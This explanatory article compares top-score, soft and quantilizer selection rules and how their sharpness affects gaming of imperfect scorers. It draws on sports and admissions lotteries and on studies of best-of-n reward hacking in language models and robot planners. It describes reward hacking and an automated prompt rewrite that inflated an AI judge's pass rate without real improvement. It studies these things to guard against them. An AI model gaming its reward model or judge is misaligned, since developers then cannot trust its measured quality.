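# Random versus top-score selection: how the sharpness of a selection rule changes the incentive to game the scorer

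## What is a selection rule, and what makes one sharper than another?

A selection rule is a procedure for picking one of several candidates based on their scores. The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest score. Other rules add some randomness, so a higher score improves a candidate's odds but doesn't guarantee selection. Scores are often imperfect, and candidates can sometimes raise them without getting any better. A long-standing idea is that this harms the selector less when the choice is partly random.

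The NBA, the North American basketball league, holds a draft lottery each year to decide which team gets first choice among the new players. The league wants that team to be a weak one, but it cannot observe weakness directly, so it looks at how many games each team lost. The league is the selector, meaning the person, program or institution that picks. The teams are the proposers, who produce the candidates, and the loss count is the scorer, the imperfect measure that ranks them. True quality is whatever the selector cares about and the score only approximates, in this case how badly a team needs help. A team that loses on purpose, which sports writers call tanking, raises its score without needing any more help. This is an example of gaming, which means raising one's score, or one's chance of selection, without raising true quality.

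The league has changed its rule several times. Until 1984, a coin flip between the teams with the worst record in each conference decided the first pick. In 1985, every team that had missed the playoffs got an equal chance. From 1990 the worst team again had the best odds, with a 16.7% chance of the first pick that rose to 25% in 1994. In 2019, the league cut that to 14% and gave the three worst teams the same odds. Under the latest change, reported in WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026), the three worst teams will each have a 5.4% chance from next year, against 8.1% for each of the seven teams just above them. An extra loss can therefore reduce the odds of a team near the bottom of the table.

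Best-of-n sampling has the same parts. A language model writes n answers to one prompt, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer) scores each answer, and a program returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. AI companies also use such methods in coding tests. R&D World describes a procedure in which Anthropic sampled several attempts at each programming problem, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest.

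*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the reward model's score the proxy reward and the answer's actual quality the true or gold reward. An exploit is an answer that the scorer rates far above its true quality. Exploits can arise without anyone intending them. If a reward model overrates long answers, some of the language model's answers will be long by chance, and those will tend to win. Exploits can also come from a search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic process that rewrote a system's instructions to score better with an AI judge. One rewrite adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not become more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual job.

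### Four rules

Suppose four candidates have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Under the top-score rule the candidate with 4 always wins. Under a plain lottery each candidate has a chance of one in four and the scores play no part. Between these two lies soft selection, which draws candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(λ × score of i) / sum over all j of exp(λ × score of j).

The inverse temperature λ sets the rule's sharpness, meaning how strongly a difference in score changes the chance of winning. With λ = 1, the four candidates get weights of about 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. These add up to 84.8, so the top candidate wins with probability 54.6/84.8, or 0.64. At λ = 0, all the weights equal 1 and the rule is a plain lottery. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the top-score rule.

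The fourth rule draws uniformly from the top fraction q of the candidates. With q = 0.5, the candidates scoring 3 and 4 each win half the time, and the other two never win.

| Rule | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery (λ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Soft selection, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Soft selection, λ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
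| Soft selection, λ = 4 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Draw from the top half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-score rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parameter λ has opposite effects in different papers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the soft version of best-of-n, divides the score by λ, a temperature, so a small λ means sharp selection. Khalaf and colleagues multiply the score by λ, as in the formula above, so a small λ means soft selection.

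*Effects of medical school selection on student motivation* (Wouters, 2017) describes an early example of soft selection, a weighted lottery for medical school places that the Dutch government introduced in the 1970s. Applicants with a school average below 6.5 out of 10 got 3 tickets, those between 6.5 and 6.9 got 4, those between 7.0 and 7.4 got 6, and those between 7.5 and 7.9 got 9. The last two steps each multiply the tickets by 1.5 for half a grade point, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8 per grade point. Applicants with an average of 8 or higher got in directly, so the rule was soft over most of its range but had a cliff at 8, where an extra tenth of a point could guarantee a place. Medical schools gradually replaced the lottery with their own selection procedures, and by 2017 all students were admitted that way.

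The draw from the top fraction has a different origin. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a version for software agents, which she called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the worry behind it with an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the agent takes the highest-scoring plan, it may well choose one that causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of the random draw with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, and nobody has to inspect each apple. This reasoning depends on where the options came from, and *Embedded Agency* asks how one would find a set that deserves this trust.

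Some research funders use a similar rule, with a fixed bar in place of a fixed fraction. Times Higher Education's *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery* (2022) reports on a scheme for grants of up to £10,000 in which evaluators screen applications for quality and a random draw decides among those that pass. The British Academy has since extended the trial. It defends the lottery as fairer to overlooked groups and as a way to reduce human bias in assessment, and does not mention gaming. With a bar, the number of candidates in the draw depends on how many clear it, so a proposer who learns to clear it by gaming joins the draw without pushing anyone else out, whereas under a top-fraction rule they would displace another candidate.

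Economists who study contests mostly use another family of rules, the Tullock contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning is proportional to their output raised to some power.

### Why the same λ can be soft or sharp

Under soft selection, if candidate A scores d points more than candidate B, A is exp(λ × d) times as likely to win. Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every score by 8 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 8. For example, scores of 8, 16, 24 and 32 at λ = 0.5 give the same probabilities as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at λ = 4, and in both cases the top candidate wins 98% of the time. A value of λ therefore means little unless we also know how far apart the scores are.

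This matters because a reward model's scores have no natural unit. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, ran into this problem in a robot-control study where a simulator scores 75 possible movements at each decision. They built three faulty versions of the simulator. The typical spread of scores was about 0.110 in one version and 0.023 in another, so the same λ would have selected almost five times as sharply in the first. They divided each score by its version's typical spread before applying the formula, so that settings were comparable across versions.

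A proposer can exploit the same dependence. At λ = 0.5, the candidate with a score of 3 has a 0.28 chance of being selected. If its proposer inflates that score to 6 while λ and the other scores stay the same, the chance rises to 0.63. At a score of 11, it is 0.95. Soft selection limits the gain from a small inflation, but on an open-ended scale a proposer can still make selection nearly certain by inflating the score enough.

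The selector can close this gap in several ways. It can cap the scores, which limits the largest possible lead. It can use ranks in place of scores, as the draw from the top half does, so that the candidate with a score of 3 keeps its one-half chance of selection however far its score is inflated. It can also divide by the spread of the scores, but the effect then depends on when it measures the spread. Khattar and colleagues measured it once, from saved sets of candidates, and kept it fixed. A fixed scale makes different settings comparable, but it does not adjust when one candidate's score rises sharply. If the selector instead recomputes the standard deviation for every new pool, a very high score also raises the divisor. The lead over the runner-up can then never exceed n/√(n − 1) standard deviations, about 2.3 for four candidates, and at λ = 1 on that scale no amount of inflation lifts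 a candidate's chance above 0.77. This bound is looser for larger pools. With 75 candidates the lead can reach 8.7 standard deviations, which at λ = 1 makes the leading candidate's selection nearly certain.

### Fewer candidates, softer selection

A rule that always takes the top score is less sharp when it chooses from fewer candidates. With n = 1, the result is whatever the generator produced. Khattar and colleagues note that this is equivalent to picking uniformly at random from a larger pool, such as 75 samples from the same generator.

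In best-of-n selection, a larger n makes the rule sharper. If everything the generator could produce is ranked by score from the 0th percentile to the 100th, the best of n independent draws lies on average at the fraction n/(n + 1) of the way up, which is the 50th percentile for one draw, the 80th for four, the 94th for sixteen and the 99th for a hundred. A uniform draw from the top fraction q lies on average at 1 − q/2. Best-of-19 therefore selects about as hard as a uniform draw from the top tenth, since both average the 95th percentile, but best-of-19 picks the very highest scores more often.

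Soft best-of-n therefore has two interacting settings, n and λ. Under the top-score rule, extra candidates raise the winner's expected score towards the highest score the generator can produce. Under the soft rule with λ fixed, extra candidates matter less and less. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the outcome approaches a fixed distribution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(λ × score) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A soft rule applied to a thousand candidates can therefore be gentler than the top-score rule applied to ten. Whether a gentler setting also yields better answers depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, since a high score may reflect true quality or an exploit.

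### Three meanings of "less gaming"

The claim that softer selection leads to less gaming can mean three different things.

The claim can be about how often a rule picks an exploit from a fixed pool. Nobody changes the candidates in response to the rule, as when a program samples ten answers from a language model and picks one. In the four-candidate example, a less sharp rule can make picking the exploit more or less likely, depending on the exploit's score. Lowering λ from 4 to 0.5 cuts the chance of picking an exploit that scores 4 from 0.98 to 0.46, but raises the chance of picking one that scores 2 from almost zero to 0.17.

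It can also be a claim about behaviour. Basketball teams know the lottery odds before the season starts, and a language model in training adjusts to whatever its developers reward. The relevant comparison is then between how much a proposer gains by inflating its score and how much it gains by improving. A softer rule reduces the gain from overtaking the leader, whether by a trick or honestly. It also gives a reason to inflate their scores to candidates who were too far behind to benefit under a sharper rule. Under the top-score rule, the candidate scoring 1 gains nothing by inflating its score to 2. At λ = 0.5, the same move raises its chance of selection from 0.10 to 0.16.

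Wahi similarly distinguishes three settings for AI systems. In the first, a fixed procedure concentrates on the high-scoring outputs of a fixed generator. In the second, developers repeatedly revise the system against an unchanged scorer. In the third, developers repair the scorer in response, and the system then adapts to the repair. A rule that works well in one setting may not work well in another.

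Finally, the claim can be about honesty in advice. Suppose a company must choose between two projects and asks advisers to forecast the profit of each. It might use a decision market, a set of markets whose prices forecast each option's result and determine which option the company takes. The forecasts are now the scores, and the people who make them are not the candidates. If the company always takes the project with the better forecast, nobody can check the forecast for the rejected project against a result. Some randomness in the choice gives each project a chance to go ahead and have its forecast tested. Honesty may then depend more on whether every option has some chance, and on how the company pays its advisers, than on how gently the odds rise with the score. A rule could be almost as sharp as the top-score rule and still give every option some chance, while a draw from the top half,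 which is much softer, gives half the options none.

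## If the candidates do not respond to the rule, does softer selection pick fewer exploits?

Even in a fixed pool, the top-scoring candidate tends to be one that the scorer has overrated. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth wins it and overpays.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even with an unbiased scorer. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

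Disappointment alone is no reason to select more softly. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The top-scoring of 10 candidates then scores, on average, 2.18 above the average candidate, of which half (1.09) is real quality and half is error. The top-scoring of 100 scores 3.55 above, of which 1.77 is real. The overrating grows with the number of candidates, but so does the quality, and a softer rule would give up some of that quality. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that they use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls noisier estimates harder. If all the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same and the top candidate is still the best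 choice.

If expected quality always rises with the score, picking the top scorer is best. Softer selection can do better only if expected quality falls as the score rises somewhere on the scale, for example because exploits are concentrated among the highest scores.

### How far best-of-n moves away from the generator

Let u be an output's score percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw from the generator is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's percentile is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-10 returns outputs at the very top ten times as often as the generator produces them, and outputs near the median about a fiftieth as often.

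Researchers usually summarise this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the rule is to return it than the generator is to produce it, then average over the outputs that the rule returns. For best-of-n, the logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n, so the divergence comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, more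 precisely when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below one. Long written answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

A small divergence can still be risky. Wahi points out that a slight shift can add a lot of probability to an exploit that the generator already produces fairly often, while a large shift may lead to outputs that the scorer judges accurately.

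### How much each rule can multiply an exploit

A more direct measure of the risk is the probability that the selected output is an exploit, divided by the probability p that a single draw from the generator is one.

Best-of-n can return the exploit only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The probability of that is at most n × p, so best-of-n is at most n times as likely to return the exploit as a single random draw.

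Soft selection from a very large pool multiplies each output's chance by exp(λ × its score) divided by the average of exp(λ × score) over everything the generator produces. That average is at least the value for the lowest score, so if the scores span a range R, the multiplier is at most exp(λR). In a pool of n candidates, the multiplier also cannot exceed n. The exponential limit is often very loose. At λ = 10 with scores between 0 and 1, it is about 22,000, but if the scores are spread evenly over that range, the top output becomes only about ten times as likely.

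Drawing from the top fraction q makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as before. Taylor's quantilizers rest on this property, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the results formally. A quantilizer makes this draw from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people took when demonstrating a task, and keeps their relative base probabilities. If actions also do harm that the score leaves out, and this harm averages k under the base distribution, the same bound limits its average under the quantilizer to at most k/q. For example, if one in a million of the base distribution's trading plans would crash the stock market, at most one in 100,000 of the plans picked by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so.

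Taylor also proved that no selector who knows only the average hidden cost under the base distribution can get a better guarantee than this. Under any other rule, the hidden costs might fall on exactly the actions whose probabilities the rule multiplies most, and the result would then be no better than a quantilizer's with the same cap.

The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only lower quality, or at least that any hidden benefit has a known upper limit. Carey shows that the guarantee fails without such a limit. A few base actions with huge hidden benefits could offset others with terrible hidden costs, so the base distribution would look harmless on average even though the top-scoring fraction contained only the costly ones. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either taking the top score or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee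 than a quantilizer.

The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy base distribution and covers only a single choice. MIRI lists repeated choices as a weak point. With q = 0.1, ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times likelier than under the base distribution.

Two rules can pick candidates at the same average score percentile but differ in how likely they are to pick an exploit. Compared with a random draw from all candidates, best-of-19 can make picking a rare exploit up to 19 times as likely, while a uniform draw from the top tenth can make it at most 10 times as likely.

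### An example with 1% exploits

Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are worthless but get the highest possible score, 1. Every other output is worth its percentile among the remaining 99%, and its score equals its worth.

Best-of-n returns something of value only if none of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. In that case the winner is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The expected true value is therefore

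0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

It starts at 0.50 for a single draw, rises to 0.77 for four, peaks at about 0.82 near n = 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100, where the pool has a 63% chance of containing an exploit.

With a very large pool and soft selection at λ = 10, the exploits contribute 0.01 × e¹⁰ to the average weight per candidate. The other outputs have an average weight of about e¹⁰/10, so they contribute about 0.099 × e¹⁰. The selector therefore picks an exploit about 9% of the time (0.01/0.109). When it picks another output, the average true value is 0.90, so the overall expected true value is again about 0.82.

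| Rule | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw (plain lottery) | 1% | 0.50 |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| Soft selection from a very large pool, λ = 10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| Soft selection from a very large pool, λ = 100 | 50% | 0.49 |
| Uniform draw from the top 14% of a very large pool | 7% | 0.87 |
| Top score from a very large pool | almost 100% | almost 0 |

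Soft selection does much better than taking the top score from the same large pool, but only about as well as taking the best of ten outputs, which requires generating far fewer. The two rules perform similarly because each makes outputs near the top about ten times as likely to be selected as under a random draw, and this multiplier shrinks at nearly the same rate for lower-scoring outputs. Even the best λ, about 11, gives 0.818, against 0.822 for best-of-10. The gain comes from selecting less sharply, and the randomness in soft selection adds no benefit beyond what a smaller n provides.

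Khalaf and colleagues found a similar match between the two kinds of rule. They introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and picks the one with the highest score. When its average score matches that of soft selection from an unlimited pool, its divergence from the generator is at most 0.007 larger.

The draw from the top 14% does somewhat better because it never returns a low-scoring output. This advantage comes more from which ranks the rule allows than from the randomness of the draw. A selector who always took the fifth-ranked of 100 outputs would get about 0.96 and would pick an exploit only about 0.3% of the time, when the pool contained five or more. That rule relies on knowing that exploits are rare and rank at the top. If exploits made up 6% of outputs, the fifth-ranked output would be an exploit 72% of the time,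 compared with 43% for the draw from the top 14%.

### The hacking threshold

The rise and fall in this example is one of four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe. As a rule gets sharper, expected true reward may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking, or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. In reward hacking, the hacking threshold is the sharpness at which expected true reward peaks.

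An imperfect scorer does not have to produce a peak. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount but still ranks them correctly, so a larger n does no harm. The grokking pattern could arise if fluent wrong answers outscored clumsy correct ones while the best answers outscored both. Mild selection would then favour the wrong answers, and a softer rule could do more damage than a sharp one.

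Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, expected true reward has at most one turning point as the selection rule gets sharper. The rule must have a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, and a higher setting must always move probability towards higher scores. More precisely, the sharper rule's density divided by the softer rule's must increase with the score, and so must the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting. True reward must also be bounded. Best-of-n meets the conditions on the rule.

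However, the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of the scores and for those between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ, which falls from 0.51 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 6, climbs back to 0.25 near n = 69 and then falls again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true reward has at most one peak or one dip across the score percentiles. In that case, a selector who raises n until quality drops has found the hacking threshold, but with a more irregular scorer, quality may peak again at a larger n.

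The decline can be more gradual than in the 1% example. In a toy case from the same paper, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it peaks around the 92nd percentile and then falls. On a scale where the best output is worth 1, the expected value of best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws and drops to 0.32 with 80.

Khalaf and colleagues derive a condition for the best λ in soft best-of-n with a fixed pool size. A small increase in λ shifts probability from candidates that score below the current weighted average to those that score above it. Expected true reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true reward within the pool, weighted by each candidate's chance of selection and averaged over the pools the generator might produce. This average is zero at the best λ if that λ lies strictly between 0 and infinity.

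Suppose a pool has four candidates with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the first three are worth their scores and the last is worth nothing. The covariance at λ = 0 is −0.25, so any selection sharper than a plain lottery makes things worse. With ten candidates scoring 1 to 10, of which only the last is worthless, the covariance at λ = 0 is 3.75, and some sharpness helps. The best sharpness for the same fault at the top of the ranking therefore depends on how much useful information the other scores contain.

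Applying this condition requires knowing the true reward of at least some outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger but more expensive judge, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best n or λ from such data. They warn that the theorem behind HedgeTune covers soft selection from an unlimited pool but not soft best-of-n, where the pool is finite and each candidate's chance of being selected also depends on which others were drawn. This makes the best λ harder to find, and simple estimates can be numerically unstable.

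### Which soft rule is best depends on the errors

The exponential formula has a worst-case justification. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies an earlier result on robust optimisation to the choice among a language model's answers. In this setting, an adversary may lower the true value of some outputs below their scores, as long as the average of exp(λ × overrating) over the generator's outputs does not exceed 1. The scorer can therefore overrate an output heavily only if the generator produces it very rarely. Under this limit, soft selection with the same λ gives the best worst-case result of any rule.

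Other budgets lead to other rules. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume instead a limit on the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's outputs. Write ε for the square root of that error and R for the highest possible reward. The generator also has to produce good answers often enough, which they measure with a coverage number C. To compute it, take a policy that gives good answers, ask how many times likelier it is than the generator to give each of them, and average over its answers. Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of that policy by no more than

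R × C × log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With the best n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in the worst case. The lower limit they prove for every method is proportional to ε. If developers cut the scorer's error to an eighth, the bound for best-of-n would fall to about a quarter, whereas the bound for a method that reached the lower limit would fall to an eighth.

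Their own method reaches it. It draws at random, giving each output a chance equal to

generator's probability × (score − t)/β

if its score is above a threshold t, and no chance otherwise. The selector chooses β, where a smaller value means sharper selection, and then sets t so that the probabilities add up to one. They call the method pessimistic because it guards against overrated outputs that the generator seldom produces. The chance rises in a straight line with the score, so the rule can multiply an exploit's probability by at most about R/β, where an exponential rule with λ = 1/β could in principle multiply it by exp(R/β). For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as the pool grows. In the 1% example, the best version of this rule gives an expected value of 0.85, between the 0.82 of best-of-10 and the 0.87 of the draw from the top 14%.

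In this setting, a random draw lets the selector search a large pool without selecting sharply, which a smaller n cannot do. In best-of-n, n sets both the size of the pool and the sharpness of selection. If good outputs are rare, the selector needs a large pool to find one, and a large pool forces sharp selection. This problem did not arise in the 1% example because good outputs were common enough for ten draws to include one.

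But randomness alone does not ensure the better guarantee. Huang and colleagues note that the exponential rule can miss it whatever the value of λ. Their result is compatible with that of Ichihara and colleagues because the two groups assume different limits on the scorer's errors. A quantilizer is the best choice under a third assumption, that the selector knows only an average hidden cost. The advantage over best-of-n also does not always matter in practice. If the good policy is at most a moderate number of times as likely as the generator to give any particular answer, best-of-n with a well-chosen n also achieves an error proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

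### When extreme overrating is not rare enough

Some selectors limit divergence from the generator directly, for example by subtracting a divergence penalty from the score. This can fail when the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the chance that an output is overrated by more than x points is 1/x². About one output in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. A rule that returns outputs from this tiny group once in every thousand selections, and otherwise picks at random from the generator's outputs, adds at least 1,000 points to the average score without improving average quality. The rule makes those outputs a billion times as likely, but its divergence from the generator is only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the best-of-2 figure. If the chance of an overrating above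 x instead fell exponentially, as e⁻ˣ, the one-in-a-trillion outputs would be overrated by about 28 points, and the same shift would add only about 0.03 to the average score. Khalaf and colleagues report that Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that training a language model with a divergence penalty can still lead to reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Heavy tails also undermine soft selection on raw scores. As the pool grows, the gap between the two highest scores tends to grow too, so for any λ above zero the top candidate is eventually selected almost every time. The score range R has no limit in this case, so exp(λR) no longer gives a finite cap. Best-of-n and the draw from the top fraction use only the order of the scores, so their caps of n and 1/q hold however large the errors are. But if most of the highest scores are due to error, picking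 from among them still gains little in quality over a plain lottery.

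## What have tests on language models and robots found?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. As they optimized harder for the trained models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

Later researchers tested whether a softer rule avoids that fall. In the tests below, the program that generates the candidates stays the same under every rule. The results therefore measure how well each rule picks from the candidates it is given. They don't measure whether a proposer would game the scorer less under a softer rule.

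### Language models with a faulty reward model

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues built the fault into the scorer themselves. They had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a second model's ratings as the true reward. The proxy score equalled the true reward except among the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of summaries, where the researchers reversed the scale so that a better summary got a lower score. They tried best-of-n with n up to 1,000 and soft selection with λ from 0 to 20, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

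With only the top 5% reversed, soft selection with the best λ produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with the same number of candidates, once n reached about 50. Reward here means the chance that the selected summary beats a randomly chosen one by at least 10%. This comparison holds n fixed, so it leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use best-of-n with fewer candidates. Best-of-n's true reward peaked at some smaller n, and stopping there would have avoided the later losses without any random draw.

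The other test was closer to practice. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses, using an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. Some of the training sets had 25% label noise, which Ichihara and colleagues describe as the level of disagreement among real annotators. Each trained model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

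True reward often rose and then fell as n grew, especially with noisy labels or little training data. In other runs it fell from the start, and in a few noisy ones it stayed flat or declined for a long stretch before rising suddenly. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

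Where true reward rose and then fell as n increased, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-n with a tuned n. Soft selection then stayed almost level as the pool grew, so an oversized pool did little damage. Where every increase in n did harm, the best λ was 0, which means choosing at random from the pool. A developer who has only preference data, and no true rewards for calibration, can compare results across several values of λ, but this still requires judgements of quality that do not come from the scorer.

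Tests by Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the benefit of selecting the top-scoring response depends heavily on the quality of the scorer. A language model wrote 128 responses to each prompt, five reward models each selected the response they scored highest, and a sixth reward model judged the results. On prompts about helpfulness, the best scorer's rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's, and a random response beat that scorer's pick only 0.8% of the time. On prompts about harmlessness, the worst scorer's rankings had a correlation of 0.09 with the judge's, and a random response beat its pick 52.7% of the time. Softening the selection rule would have made the selected responses much worse in the first case but would have done no harm in the second.

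The same researchers tested a soft rule with an exponential formula. On general instructions, it won only 4.7% to 28.0% of comparisons with best-of-128, and with three of the five scorers it did worse than a random pick. This is weak evidence against soft selection in general, because their formula also multiplies each response's weight by the probability that the language model gives it. The 128 responses already came from that model, so likely responses, which tend to be shorter, seem to have had a double advantage.

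### Robots with a faulty simulator

Khattar and colleagues tested several values of λ on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to complete 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without grasping objects wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed 75 short movements. The scorer, a separate simulation, predicted the result of each movement over five control steps and weighted safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the selected movement and then decided again.

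The researchers put three faults into the scorer. In two of them, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. For the third, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. They ran each task ten times per setting, so each number below comes from 600 runs. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

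| Fault in the scorer | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Runs with a violation, top score | Runs with a violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (λ = 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (λ = 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (λ = 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a constraint in 10.3%. Under the two arm faults, very soft selection (λ = 0.5) lost most of the gain over this baseline.

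The two settings that helped most were still fairly sharp. Khattar and colleagues measured λ relative to the typical spread of scores, so at λ = 16 a movement that scores higher than another by a quarter of that spread is about 55 times as likely to be chosen. A rule this sharp differs from the top-score rule mainly when several movements have almost the same score.

The gains are also uncertain. With 600 runs per setting, the standard error of a difference between two settings could be as large as 2.9 percentage points, and safe completion improved by only 4.3 and 4.4 points under the two arm faults. The researchers tried four λ values, and the table shows favourable ones. Soft selection with a faulty simulator also had a higher rate of safe completion than the 49.8% that the top-score rule reached with a perfect simulator. Luck may explain part of this. It is also possible that the score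 misleads the robot even when the simulation is exact, because the score covers only the next five steps.

A smaller n sometimes worked better than a softer rule. In the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulation, the top-score rule completed 82% of runs safely with 30 candidates but only 70% with 75. Soft selection from 75 candidates at λ = 16 completed 68% safely. It reduced violations from 18% to 12%, but the top-score rule with 30 candidates had 10%. The researchers chose this group of tasks after seeing the results, so it probably overstates the harm from a large n, though a larger set of runs on the same tasks also showed a drop, from 77% to 64%. Averaged over all 60 tasks and the three faults, taking the top score from 75 candidates completed 47.0% of runs safely, slightly more than no selection.

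### Why unsafe movements get through

A rule can pick an unsafe movement for two reasons. Sometimes the scorer predicts the violation, but the movement makes so much progress that it still has the highest total score. A selector can prevent this by excluding every movement with a predicted violation. In other cases the simulation is wrong and the scorer predicts no violation, so the movement passes this filter and is ranked on progress alone.

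Khattar and colleagues tried such a filter on recorded decisions from 40 of the tasks, with noise in the object positions. The filtered rule picked an unsafe movement at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75 candidates. Part of this increase may come from difficult decisions, because the 5-candidate count leaves out 268 decisions at which no movement looked safe. But unsafe picks that had looked safe also became more common under the arm faults, where the researchers used no filter and excluded no decisions. The number rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

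With more candidates, it is more likely that one is dangerous but looks safe and makes fast progress. One example could be a path that passes close to an obstacle, because the path is short and a small error in the obstacle's estimated position hides the collision. Soft selection does not detect this danger either. It helps only by sometimes picking other high-scoring movements, and it can also pick a movement that the scorer predicted to be dangerous.

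### Softer selection without a random draw

A selector that can average its candidates can reduce sharpness without drawing at random. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied robots that do this. Their planner starts from a trained policy's plan, creates 256 noisy variations of it, and weights each by the exponential of λ times its score. The robot then carries out the first action of the weighted average. The scorer is a reward model trained on human or synthetic comparisons of short clips.

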